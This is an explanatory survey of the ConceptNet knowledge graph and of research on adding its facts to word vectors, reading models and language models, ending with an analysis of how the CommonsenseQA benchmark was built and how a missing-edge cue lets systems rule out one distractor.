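# ConceptNet and language models: whether explicit knowledge graphs improve neural reasoning

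## ConceptNet and the two ways of giving machines common sense (1984 to 2017)

ConceptNet is a free, public network of everyday facts in which named relations link words and phrases. Its makers built it to give computers commonsense knowledge, the things that nearly every adult knows and hardly anyone bothers to state. For example, if Anna buys a carton of milk, walks home and puts it away, almost anyone would infer that the milk is in the refrigerator, though the story doesn't mention one, and would know that milk goes off when it gets warm.

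A program can get those facts in two ways. In the knowledge-driven approach, people write the facts down in a form the program can look up. This knowledge is explicit, so a person can read it and correct or delete a wrong fact. In the data-driven approach, the program processes a large amount of text in which milk and refrigerators often appear together, and adjusts itself until it reproduces the pattern. The resulting knowledge is implicit, spread over millions or billions of numbers, none of which represents the fact about milk. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off between the two approaches. Models trained on text cover a broad range of knowledge but do poorly at structured reasoning, such as handling negation. Networks of written facts suit structured reasoning and can show the path that led to an answer, but they have gaps and errors.

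The argument for writing common-sense facts down is that people leave out what everyone knows when they write. A newspaper will report milk that made a school ill, but not milk that stayed safe in a refrigerator. Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, cite the rarity of such facts in text as a reason to use other sources. The argument against is that there is no obvious end to these facts, and people have to enter them a few at a time. In 1984 there was little text for machines to learn from, and the first large projects all took the knowledge-driven approach. Whether enough text makes it unnecessary to write the facts down became the main dispute of the 2020s.

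### From Cyc to Open Mind Common Sense

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984. Trained staff entered common sense by hand as statements in formal logic, such as ∀x (Milk(x) ∧ LeftWarm(x) → Spoils(x)), which means that any milk left in the warm spoils. A program can combine such statements by strict deduction and reach conclusions that nobody entered, but every contributor must master the notation and decide exactly what each symbol covers. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020) notes that Cyc's owner calls it the broadest and most complete collection of its kind, and that this claim is hard to check because Cyc is proprietary.

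Open Mind Common Sense, which Push Singh, Marvin Minsky, Catherine Havasi and others started at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, took the opposite approach. It collected common sense from ordinary people and recorded it in English instead of a formal notation. The project's website opened to the public a year later, and over 15,000 people eventually typed in more than a million facts, such as "The sun is very hot" and "A coat is used for keeping warm". Contributors wrote their own sentences at first, but later the site gave them templates with two blanks to fill.

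Those sentences became ConceptNet, first released in 2004. Software matches each sentence against a list of common patterns. The pattern determines the relation, and the words in its two open slots become the concepts. The result is a triple, one fact written as (concept, relation, concept). The project's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, shows a volunteer's sentence, "You can use an example to explain something", and the triple it became, (example, UsedFor, explain something). The database keeps the sentence and the volunteer's user name with the triple. Triples are much easier to collect than logical formulas, but they hold less information. For example, a triple has no place for the condition "if left warm" in the formula about milk.

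### How ConceptNet 5.5 works

Most later research builds on the version that Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) presented in *ConceptNet 5.5*. Robyn Speer led its development at Luminoso, a text-analysis company that grew out of the MIT work. ConceptNet 5.5 is a knowledge graph in which nodes are concepts and each edge from one node to another is labeled with a relation.

A node is a word or short phrase in some language. The English word "lead" is one node, though it can mean a metal or a dog's leash. Speer and her co-authors chose this design because ordinary text is ambiguous in the same way, so a program can find a node by matching strings. Up to version 5.4, the software cut English words down to their root forms, which turned "United States" into "unite state". Version 5.5 keeps words as people write them and links "driving" to "drive" with an edge named FormOf.

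The edges use a fixed core of 36 relations that apply in every language. AtLocation links a thing to its location, Causes links an event to its effect, and others include UsedFor, PartOf, HasPrerequisite and Desires. Most relations have a direction, so a wheel is PartOf a car but not the reverse. A few, such as Synonym and RelatedTo, apply in both directions.

Every edge also has a weight, a number that represents how much support the fact has. When Liu (2015) asked the project's mailing list *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Speer answered that an edge's weight is the sum of the weights from all its sources. The import code for each source sets its starting values ad hoc. In practice, the weight rises with the number of volunteers who entered the same fact. Among the edges on ConceptNet's site, those with one contribution usually have a weight of 1.0, those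 with three usually have 2.83, and the edge from milk to the fridge, with fifteen, has 6.63. A weight is therefore not a probability that the fact is true. Weights from different sources are also hard to compare. A user who read the import code in 2018 found defaults of 0.25 or 1.0 for dictionary entries and values from 0.1 to above 15 for facts from a word game.

To build the graph, Speer and colleagues combined the Open Mind sentences with Wiktionary (a dictionary written by volunteers), WordNet (a database of word meanings compiled by linguists), a Japanese dictionary, facts from Wikipedia's information boxes, and a hierarchy of categories from OpenCyc, a free extract of Cyc. They also used Verbosity, a game whose players give everyday facts as clues to a hidden word. Wiktionary supplies 18.1 million of the graph's little over 21 million edges, but the common-sense facts come mostly from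 Open Mind's volunteers and the games.

### Why published sizes differ

Speer and colleagues report that the full graph has over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes, in many languages. Question-answering papers in the following years nearly always use a smaller graph, and they often call it ConceptNet without saying that it is only part of the whole. Yasunaga and colleagues, for example, report 799,273 nodes and 2,487,810 edges. That is the English part, which has about an eighth of the full graph's edges and is used because the benchmarks are in English.

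Even English-only counts depend on how the data is cleaned. Liu and colleagues removed every non-English node from version 5.6, lowercased the rest and stripped punctuation, which left over a million nodes. Before using the graph to answer questions, they kept only 31 of its 47 relation types and merged those into 17. Counts also differ between versions. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists more than 34 million rows for version 5.7.

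| Source of the count | What it covers | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speer and colleagues | version 5.5, all languages | over 8 million | over 21 million |
| TensorFlow | version 5.7, all languages | not given | 34,074,917 |
| Liu and colleagues | version 5.6, English only | 1,080,759 | 3,009,636 |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | English extract for question answering | 799,273 | 2,487,810 |

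### Anna's milk in the graph

A subgraph is the small part of a knowledge graph that a program pulls out for one question. For the question about Anna's milk it could include these edges, all of them really in ConceptNet:

- (milk, AtLocation, fridge), weight 6.63
- (carton of milk, AtLocation, refrigerator), weight 2.83
- (milk, IsA, dairy product)
- (refrigerator, Synonym, fridge)
- (refrigerator, UsedFor, keeping food from spoiling)
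- (refrigerator, AtLocation, house)

A program that starts at "milk" reaches "fridge" in one step, then follows the synonym edge to "refrigerator", whose listed purpose is to keep food from spoiling. This gives the program the answer and much of the reason for it. But none of the six edges records that warmth spoils milk, and the program must infer that milk counts as food. The list also shows a drawback of using plain phrases as nodes. "Fridge" and "refrigerator" are separate entries, as are "milk" and "carton of milk", so what volunteers wrote about one does not automatically attach to the other.

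### What is wrong with it

Gaps in ConceptNet are easy to find. Its entry *en refrigerator* lists six locations for a refrigerator, including a garage and a hospital drug storeroom, but not a kitchen. Liu and colleagues compared ConceptNet with Small World of Words, a collection for which more than 90,000 people wrote down the first words that came to mind when they saw a cue word. Only 15% of these word associations are also in ConceptNet.

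The same comparison also found that the English graph is sparsely linked, with 2.78 edges per node against 12.78 in the word-association network. Part of that difference comes from how the two collections grew. The association study gave every cue word to many people, whereas ConceptNet took in many rare dictionary words, and 24% of its concepts do not occur at all in Google's large corpus of book phrases. A common word like "refrigerator" has dozens of edges. Still, sparse linking means that a program often needs more steps to connect two ideas. "Water" and "garden" are direct neighbours in the association network but two steps apart in ConceptNet.

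Most edges, moreover, do not state everyday facts like those about milk. Shen and Kejriwal drew a random sample of 4 million triples from version 5.7, across all languages, and counted them by relation. Three relations, RelatedTo, Synonym and FormOf, made up about 81% of the sample, while AtLocation, UsedFor and Causes together made up about 0.5%. RelatedTo, the vaguest relation, had 1.5 million triples. ConceptNet's documentation page *Relations* defines it as some positive relationship whose nature cannot be determined from the data. A RelatedTo edge between "umbrella" and "rain" therefore does not specify that umbrellas keep rain off.

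ConceptNet also contains noise, including jokes. It lists a wiener dog among the things found in a refrigerator, and one volunteer entered the civil service as a place to find a sloth. Its entry for *en umbrella* gives "a Charlie Chaplin film" as a location and, because it mixes several senses of the word, classes an umbrella as a type of union. Filtering by weight removes much of this noise, but it also removes true facts that only one person entered. Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, reproduces the makers' warning that the volunteers' sentences are "not necessarily true, useful, or appropriate".

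The last weakness is in the format, so cleaning the data cannot fix it. A triple does not specify when it is true. Milk may be in a cow, on a shop shelf or in a fridge at home, depending on the circumstances. ConceptNet has a HasContext relation, but it marks the subject area or dialect in which people use a word, not the circumstances in which a fact is true. The maintainers ran into this problem when offensive terms from Wiktionary appeared as synonyms of ordinary words. In the release notes for ConceptNet 5.8, they wrote that a dictionary can explain that a term is a slur, whereas "the edges in ConceptNet appear with no context". They left such edges out.

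### Language models, and what it means to augment one

The central tool of the data-driven approach is the language model, a neural network trained to predict words in large amounts of text. Given "Anna put the milk in the", it assigns a probability to each word that might follow. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and the adjustable numbers in them are its weights. Training compares each prediction with the word that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. These weights are unrelated to ConceptNet's edge weights, each of which belongs to one fact.

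A neural network can only calculate with numbers, so it represents each word as a vector, or embedding, which is a list of, say, 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Vectors capture relatedness well but can blur finer distinctions. When Shen and Kejriwal computed vectors from ConceptNet's triples, the relation Desires and its opposite, NotDesires, had similar ones.

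Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model gains its implicit knowledge by learning to predict words from a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a specific task, such as a few thousand questions with their correct answers, and changes the weights much less.

Researchers compare systems by accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues raised a language model's accuracy from 73.8% to 75.6% by adding ConceptNet, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. Accuracy across repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so it takes several runs to confirm a gain of this size.

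Augmenting a language model means giving it explicit knowledge in addition to what it learned in pretraining. From about 2016, researchers did this with ConceptNet in four main ways, any of which could supply the fact that milk is found in a fridge. The first adjusts the word vectors, so that the list of numbers representing "milk" moves closer to the one for "fridge". The second runs a graph neural network, which computes over a graph by passing numbers along its edges, on the subgraph for each question and combines its output with the language model's. The third turns triples into sentences or practice questions and trains the model further on them, so that the explicit facts become implicit. The fourth looks up triples when a question arrives and gives them to the model as text alongside the question. This last method can leave the model's weights unchanged, but without a good filter it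 also adds unhelpful triples, such as one that places a sloth in the civil service.

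## ConceptNet in word vectors and reading models before BERT (2015 to 2018)

Researchers first brought ConceptNet into neural systems through word vectors. Until Google released the pretrained language model BERT in late 2018, a typical system began by looking up a ready-made vector for each word, and these vectors supplied most of what it drew from large bodies of text. Two free sets were widely used: word2vec, trained on 100 billion words of Google News, and GloVe, trained on 840 billion words of web pages. To add a graph, researchers could either retrain the vectors with the graph included or adjust the finished vectors.

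### Retrofitting

Adjusting finished vectors is much cheaper. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, introduced a method that needs only the vectors and a list of linked word pairs, and that takes about five seconds for a graph of 100,000 words. Retrofitting starts from the original vectors, written q̂, and looks for new vectors q that make this sum as small as possible:

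Ψ = Σ αᵢ ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σ βᵢⱼ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over all words and grows as a word moves away from its original position, so minimizing it alone would leave every word in place. The second sum runs once over every linked pair and grows with the distance between the two words, so minimizing it alone would move all connected words to one point. The weights α and β set how much each kind of distance counts.

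Setting the derivative for one word to zero, with the other words held still, gives the best position for that word:

qᵢ = (αᵢ q̂ᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ qⱼ) / (αᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Faruqui and colleagues set every α to 1 and every β to 1 divided by the word's number of links. Each update therefore puts a word's vector halfway between its original position and the average of its neighbours. The program makes about ten passes through the vocabulary, after which the vectors hardly move.

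Suppose that training on text alone gives "milk" the vector (1, 0) and "fridge" the vector (0, 1), and that the graph has one edge between them. Their cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, is 0. The first update moves "milk" to the midpoint of the two vectors, (0.5, 0.5). "Fridge" then moves to the midpoint of its original vector and the new "milk", (0.25, 0.75). A second round gives (0.625, 0.375) and (0.3125, 0.6875), and the values settle at (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The cosine similarity is now 0.8, and Ψ has fallen from 2 to 2/3. The calculation does not use the relation's name, so an AtLocation edge has the same effect as a Synonym edge, and an Antonym edge would pull opposites together.

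Faruqui and colleagues used WordNet, a paraphrase database called PPDB, and FrameNet, which groups words by the kind of situation they describe, but not ConceptNet. On 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL English exam, PPDB raised the accuracy of the word2vec vectors from 85.3% to 96.0%. But a graph can also damage good vectors, depending on what its links mean. WordNet's synonyms lowered the same vectors' accuracy by 13.6 points on grammatical analogies such as "walking" to "walked", because the links connect words by meaning and blur their grammatical differences. FrameNet made the GloVe vectors worse on all three tests of word similarity, probably because its groups are so abstract that "push" and "growth" fall into the same one.

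### ConceptNet Numberbatch

Speer and colleagues used ConceptNet to build word vectors called ConceptNet Numberbatch. These developed from a mixture of word2vec, GloVe, PPDB and ConceptNet that Speer and Chin presented in *An Ensemble Method to Produce High-Quality Word Embeddings* (2016). Numberbatch changes retrofitting in several ways.

It extends the vocabulary to words that occur only in the graph. Such a word has no original vector, so its α is 0 and its vector becomes a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. The β values follow ConceptNet's edge weights, so facts with more support have more influence. This also works across languages. The Czech word "studený" gets a usable vector because an edge links it to "cold", even though the original vectors were trained only on English text.

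Retrofitting pulls every word's vector towards those of heavily connected words such as "person", so the program then subtracts the average vector from each one to keep the words distinguishable. Finally, Speer and colleagues retrofitted word2vec and GloVe separately, joined each word's two vectors end to end, and compressed the result to 300 numbers per word.

Word vectors are usually tested against human judgment. People rate how related the words in each pair are, and the score is the correlation between their ranking of the pairs and the ranking by vector similarity, where 1 means identical order. Numberbatch scored 0.866 on MEN-3000, a set of common words, and 0.810 on MTurk-771, which Speer and colleagues had not used in development. On all four English sets, including Rare Words, it beat word2vec, GloVe and LexVec, another set of vectors from text, by more than the margin of error.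 However, Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2018), in *CARD-660*, found that the human ratings in Rare Words were unreliable. More important, Numberbatch combines ConceptNet with two text sources, and the comparison did not include word2vec and GloVe merged without ConceptNet, so it is uncertain how much the graph contributed.

Numberbatch answered 56.1% of 374 SAT analogy questions correctly, compared with 48.6% for word2vec, the best of the text-only vectors, and 57.0% for the average college applicant. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, from 51.0% to 61.2% for Numberbatch and from 43.6% to 53.7% for word2vec. The analogy method used only vector arithmetic, so it ignored ConceptNet's relation names, which seem well suited to analogies.

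Numberbatch's gain disappeared on the Story Cloze Test, the test closest to common sense, in which a program reads a four-sentence story and picks the sensible ending from two. Speer and colleagues averaged the word vectors of the story and chose the ending whose average was nearest. Numberbatch scored 59.4% and LexVec 59.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Better vectors for single words did not make the method better at predicting which event follows another.

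Numberbatch had its best-known success at SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing. The 2017 task on word similarity covered English, German, Spanish, Italian and Farsi. In *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2*, Speer and Lowry-Duda (2017) report that Numberbatch came first in every language except Farsi and in all ten language pairs. Its combined score within single languages was 0.743, against 0.598 for the organisers' baseline, NASARI. Because NASARI already combined written knowledge with text statistics, the margin does not show how much a graph adds on its own.

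Much of the margin came from how Numberbatch handled missing words. The task required a score for every pair, and Numberbatch had fallback rules for words without a vector, such as borrowing the vector of an English word with the same spelling. Without these rules, its score fell to 0.641. The English result is a cleaner comparison because it depends less on borrowing. There, Numberbatch scored 0.747 without the rules, against 0.683 for the baseline. A variant with added word statistics from translated film subtitles would have scored higher, at 0.759.

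A year later Luminoso entered a SemEval task on telling similar words apart, such as "cappuccino" and "espresso". Its system, which combined Numberbatch with four other resources, took second place. According to ConceptNet's blog (2018), the organisers said that systems that used knowledge bases did much better than those without.

### Relations as input features: TriAN

Understanding a passage takes more than knowing which words are similar, so in 2018 several teams gave facts from knowledge graphs to reading models, neural networks that answer questions about a text. For the competition *SemEval-2018 Task 11*, Ostermann, Roth and colleagues (2018) collected 2,119 short stories about everyday activities and 13,939 questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a narrator in a sauna sat on the floor or on a bench. The answer isn't in the story, but anyone who has been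 in a sauna would choose the bench. About 27% of the questions required this kind of everyday knowledge, and the rest could be answered from the text.

*Yuanfudao at SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes TriAN, a system built at the Chinese online-education company Yuanfudao. For each word in the story, the program checks whether ConceptNet has an edge from that word to any word in the question or the answer. If so, it attaches ten numbers that represent the relation, choosing one at random if there are several relations. For example, if the story contains "milk" and an answer contains "fridge", the program attaches the ten numbers for AtLocation to "milk", alongside its 300-number GloVe vector and some grammatical information. Training adjusts the ten numbers like any other weights. They represent only the type of relation, so they don't identify "fridge" as the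 other end of the edge.

The rest of TriAN uses attention, which became standard in these models. To relate a story word to the question, the network compares the word's vector with the vector of every question word, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the question's vectors. It does the same between story and answer, and between question and answer. Recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary, then condense each text so that the model can score the answer.

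A single TriAN model answered 81.94% of the test questions correctly with ConceptNet and 81.08% without it, a difference of 24 questions out of 2,797. Wang and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs. A gap this small calls for caution, since removing the attention between story and question also raised the test score, to 82.20%. Pretraining on RACE, a set of nearly 100,000 questions from English exams, helped more than ConceptNet did, and accuracy fell to 80.51% without that pretraining.

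An average of nine TriAN models reached 83.95%, and Ostermann and colleagues ranked it first among the 11 teams that described their systems. On the full leaderboard of 24 teams, a group from iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology did slightly better, with 84.13%. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2018) report in *HFL-RC System at SemEval-2018 Task 11* that their model used no external knowledge. The system from MITRE, an American research organisation, also used none and scored 82.27%. In *MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2018) also trained a network on the answer options alone, without the story or question, and it still answered 71.9% of the development questions (those set aside for tuning) correctly. Many right answers could evidently be recognised from their wording, so the competition is a weak test of common sense.

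The best evidence for ConceptNet comes from the common-sense questions. Two of the 11 teams used the graph. TriAN used its relations, and a Spanish team's system used Numberbatch vectors. Both got 82% of these questions right, the highest score, although the Spanish system scored only 75% overall. The best team without a graph got 80%, and most differences between the leading teams on these questions were not statistically significant. Ostermann and colleagues judged that such resources helped, but that the benefit was "relatively small". They suggested that the stories were easy and that systems could learn some common sense from the training stories.

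Better pretraining soon produced a much larger gain. *Incorporating Relation Knowledge into Commonsense Reading Comprehension with Multi-task Learning* (2019) reports 87.53% for BERT on the same test, 5.6 points above a single TriAN model. Extra training on relations between words added 0.7 points to BERT's score.

### Facts in a memory: the Knowledgeable Reader

TriAN keeps little of each fact, reducing it to ten numbers. *Knowledgeable Reader* (Mihaylov and Frank, 2018) kept the whole triple and let the network choose among many triples. It used the Children's Book Test, in which a program is given 20 sentences from a story and fills a blank in the next one from ten candidate words.

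For every question, the program searches about 630,000 triples from ConceptNet's Open Mind part. A concept earns 4 points if it matches a candidate answer, 3 if it matches the question and 2 if it matches the story. The program adds the points of a triple's two concepts and keeps the 50 highest-scoring triples, with an equal share for each candidate so that common words don't crowd out rare ones. A recurrent network then reads each triple's subject, relation and object in that order and turns them into vectors, so the object's vector also reflects the subject and relation.

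These vectors form a memory in which each triple's subject is a key and its object is the value. For each word in the story and the question, the model compares the word's vector with every key and uses the resulting weights to average the values. It then mixes the result in equal parts with the word's own vector. Finally, it compares the vector at the blank with the vectors of each candidate, both with and without the added knowledge, and picks the candidate with the highest total score.

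One question describes a girl who brushes the feathers from a bird's ____ and kisses its closed eyes. The answer is "head", which the model scored low from the text alone. The 50 triples did not include the fact that eyes are part of a head, but they did include (ear, PartOf, head), which received the largest weight. Two facts about animals and birds had the next largest weights, and together these facts gave "head" the highest score. A reader can inspect these weights, which Mihaylov and Frank count as an advantage over a model that stores its knowledge only in its parameters.

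On questions whose answer is a common noun, accuracy rose from 64.8% without the memory to 67.6% with it, or 71 more correct answers out of 2,500. On names it rose from 70.3% to 71.4%. A smaller gain on names makes sense, since ConceptNet has little about characters in a children's book. On common nouns, the model remained below the best system without a graph, which read the text several times and scored 71.9%, and below people, who scored 81.6%.

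Mihaylov and Frank also varied which triples the memory could hold for the common-noun questions:

| Triples available | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.20% | 64.80% |
| all 630,000 | 71.40% | 66.72% |
| without five general relations such as IsA and Synonym | 71.85% | 67.64% |
| WordNet's only | 70.70% | 68.48% |

Every version beat the model without facts, but WordNet's triples about word meanings did best on the test questions. The gain may therefore come as much from information about which words are related as from everyday facts about the world. The memory also lacked knowledge of events, such as the difference between putting clothes on and taking them off.

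### Reporting bias

The gains were small, but they fitted the old argument for writing common sense down, which was that if people rarely state such facts, vectors learned from text must miss them and a graph should fill the gap. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, named and measured reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, phrases with "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and those with "breathed" 725,000 times. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, though a motorcycle is hundreds of times more likely to crash per mile.

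Gordon and Van Durme trace this to the way people talk. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow, and they don't report that a man has two legs. ConceptNet's developers made the same point in 2007, writing that people "tend not to provide information which is obvious or extraneous", and used it to argue for asking volunteers for such information. The competition paper *Luminoso at SemEval-2018 Task 10* (2018) opens by stating that word vectors work best when they learn from both text and a graph of general knowledge.

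Gordon and Van Durme's own evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Their counts show that text distorts frequencies, which misleads a program that assumes frequent claims are true, but they do not show that the facts are absent. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Gordon and Van Durme list such indirect clues as a way around the bias, and say only that "at worst" the bias sets an upper limit on what a machine can learn from text. How serious the gap is depends on how well a system uses the clues, and the word vectors of the time, which gave each word one fixed list of numbers, used them poorly.

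Wang and colleagues had benefited from ConceptNet but doubted that people could fill the gap in common-sense knowledge by hand. They wrote that humans get their common sense from constant contact with the world, and that it is "quite hopeless to enumerate all" of the facts that make it up.

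## CommonsenseQA, a benchmark written from ConceptNet (2018 to 2019)

The tests available in 2018 measured common sense poorly. In the SemEval reading competition, a program could find most answers in the story or guess them from the options. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, had only 150 examples. SWAG, a large set of questions about what happens next in a scene, was too easy, because BERT matched people on it soon after the dataset's release. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that come with no text, that nearly anyone can answer and that language models get wrong. They started from ConceptNet's triples. Most later claims about ConceptNet and language models rest on this benchmark, so how it was built matters.

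### From triples to questions

ConceptNet held 32 million triples at the time. Talmor and colleagues kept 22 of its relations, dropping the vaguest, such as RelatedTo, and those that language researchers had already studied heavily, such as IsA. They also dropped triples in which either concept was not English or was longer than four words, and triples whose two concepts were spelled almost alike. This left 236,208 triples. In each one, the first concept is the question concept, which the question has to mention, and the second is the answer concept.

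A multiple-choice question also needs wrong answers, or distractors. Distractors drawn at random from ConceptNet would be easy to spot, so Talmor and colleagues grouped the triples into about 43,000 sets of three, each sharing a question concept and a relation. One set links "river" by AtLocation to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the question concept and its three targets and wrote one question for each target. Only that target could be the correct answer, not the other two. For the target "waterfall", a worker asked where on a river someone could fill a cup by holding it upright on a sunny day. For "bridge", the question was where to stand to watch the water fall and stay dry. Workers also had to avoid words that would give the answer away, such as "open" when the answer was "door".

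The worker then added two more distractors to each question, one from the other ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the question concept and one of the worker's own. The waterfall question got "pebble" and "mountain", so its five options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain.

Finally, two other workers answered each question, and it stayed in the set if at least one of them was right. Of the 16,242 questions written, 12,247 remained, at a cost of 33 cents each. The version that Tel Aviv University's language-processing group, TAU NLP, offers for download has 12,102.

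A question could pass the check even if one of its two checkers got it wrong, and some answers are debatable. The third river question asks where a person is if they are crossing with wet feet and a dry body. The official answer is "valley", and it is hard to see why "bank" is worse. In *KagNet*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) object to a question about what constant travel to new places is likely to be. The official answer is "exhilarating" rather than "exhausting", which they consider more a matter of personality than common sense.

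The questions draw on a small part of ConceptNet. AtLocation supplied 47.3% of them and Causes another 17.3%, though the two relations together make up less than about 0.5% of the full graph's edges. The workers never saw the relation, however, so their questions are not limited to locations and causes. "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation triple but is about social convention. Ten of the 122 workers wrote more than 85% of the questions, so the style is less varied than one would expect from that many writers.

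### The first scores

Talmor and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the questions, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 10%. As a check, they also ran an easy version of the test that replaced the distractors with random ConceptNet concepts.

| System | Accuracy | With random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| blind guess | 20% | 20% |
| closest word vector, GloVe | 22.3% | 26.8% |
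| closest word vector, Numberbatch | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| BiDAF++, a reading model given web search results | 32.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT, OpenAI's first language model of that name | 45.5% | 87.2% |
| BERT-large, the larger version of BERT | 55.9% | 92.3% |
| people | 88.9% | not given |

The two word-vector methods in the table need no training on the questions. They average the vectors of the question's words and pick the option whose vector is nearest. Numberbatch, which was built partly from ConceptNet, places linked concepts close together. With random distractors, the right answer is usually the only option linked to the question concept, and Numberbatch doubles GloVe's score. With the real distractors, most of which are also linked to the question concept, its lead shrinks to seven points. After training on the questions, all three networks that Talmor and colleagues tried with both kinds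 of vectors scored 2.7 to 5.3 points higher with GloVe.

BERT-large had no access to ConceptNet and beat every other model tested, so a good deal of the required knowledge must already have been in its weights. Talmor and colleagues sorted 100 development questions by type to see where it failed. It got 77.7% right when the wording hinted at the answer, but only 23.8% when the question had two conditions and a distractor met just one. For instance, a model asked what can hold a book during travel has to choose a suitcase over the Library of Congress. The researchers estimated from the learning curve that BERT-large would reach only about 75% accuracy with 100,000 training questions.

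The 88.9% human accuracy reported for CommonsenseQA comes from majority votes on a small sample. Talmor and colleagues picked 100 questions at random and took the majority answer of five workers who had not written any questions. If five people each answered 75% of the questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, at least three of them would be right about 90% of the time. Real people share misunderstandings, so a typical worker probably scored above 75%, but we can't tell from the vote by how much. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94%. Later papers nevertheless treated 88.9% as the threshold for human-level performance.

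Talmor and colleagues also made a second split, in which no question concept in the test set occurred in training. BERT-large scored 63.6% on it, higher than on the random split, even though the question concepts were new. They suspect that memorisation hurts performance on the random split. A model that learns from a training question to associate "river" with "waterfall" would tend to choose "waterfall" again for a test question about rivers that has a different answer. They made the random split the official one because it was harder.

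### The missing edge

The method that made the distractors difficult also often lets a program rule one out by looking up the five options in ConceptNet, without understanding the question. The three targets and the distractor taken from ConceptNet are all linked to the question concept by the same relation, while the distractor that the worker made up usually has no edge to it. The published data names the question concept and the answer concepts, so the program doesn't have to work out which words to look up. A network that receives the edges can also learn this pattern in training, because the option without an edge is almost never the right one.

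Eliminating one wrong option raises the chance that a blind guess is right from one in five to one in four. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and each of the other four options 0.125. Without one wrong option, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.875, so the right answer's share rises to 0.50 / 0.875, or about 0.57. In general, a probability p becomes p / (1 − w), where w is the probability the model gave the eliminated option.

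A higher probability changes the model's choice only on questions where it would have picked the option the worker invented. If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the four distractors, the same formula gives the effect on accuracy. A model that is right on 50% of the questions picks the invented option on 12.5% of them. Once that option is ruled out, it gets 57% of those questions right, which raises its total accuracy to 57%. On this assumption, BERT-large would rise from 55.9% to about 63%, while a model at 90% would rise only to about 92%.

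*Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that looks up facts in ConceptNet and other sources and adds them to the question. The paper gives two example questions that this system answered correctly and that a large language model without these facts got wrong.

| Question | Linked to the question concept | Not linked | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a treat that your dog will enjoy? | petted, affection, bone, lots of attention (dog, Desires) | salad | bone |
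| What has a surface with many sides? | tetrahedron, object, geometry problem, lake (surface, AtLocation) | triangle | tetrahedron |

Xu and colleagues explain that the graph rules out "salad" because a dog does not desire salads, and "triangle" because a triangle has no surface. But ConceptNet contains neither fact. It only lacks the corresponding edges, and it has too many gaps for a missing edge to show that a statement is false. The four edges it does have don't help choose among the remaining options, since a dog desires both affection and a bone. To narrow four options to one, a system needs the information that a treat is something to eat, and in these two cases that information came from outside the ConceptNet edges.

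In a footnote to its *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*, TAU NLP marks the systems that use ConceptNet and warns that the graph may help them filter out the human-written distractor, "potentially reducing the problem to a 4-way multi-choice". According to the group's main page, the leaderboard is not accepting submissions that use ConceptNet. An earlier, discontinued version of the benchmark had only three options per question. If these were the three targets, all of them had a ConceptNet edge, and the clue appeared only when two distractors were added to make the test harder.

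Sources disagree about how many options lack an edge. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes both added distractors as unconnected to the question concept, which would let a program eliminate two options and guess right one time in three. The account by Talmor and colleagues and the two printed examples both indicate that only one option is unconnected. Cui and colleagues also checked whether word counts in a million Wikipedia articles give the answer away. The right answer was the option that appeared most often alongside the question concept in only 18.2% of questions, slightly worse than guessing. Simple association in ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to the answers, though this count doesn't test whether text exposes the invented option.

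The size of the effect is inferred from how the workers wrote the questions, and actual systems may show a larger or smaller one. The formula predicts that RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT trained on much more text, would rise from 68.7% to 74.5%. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raised it to 73.6% by adding only edge counts. Those counts also include edge types, so the agreement may be partly luck.

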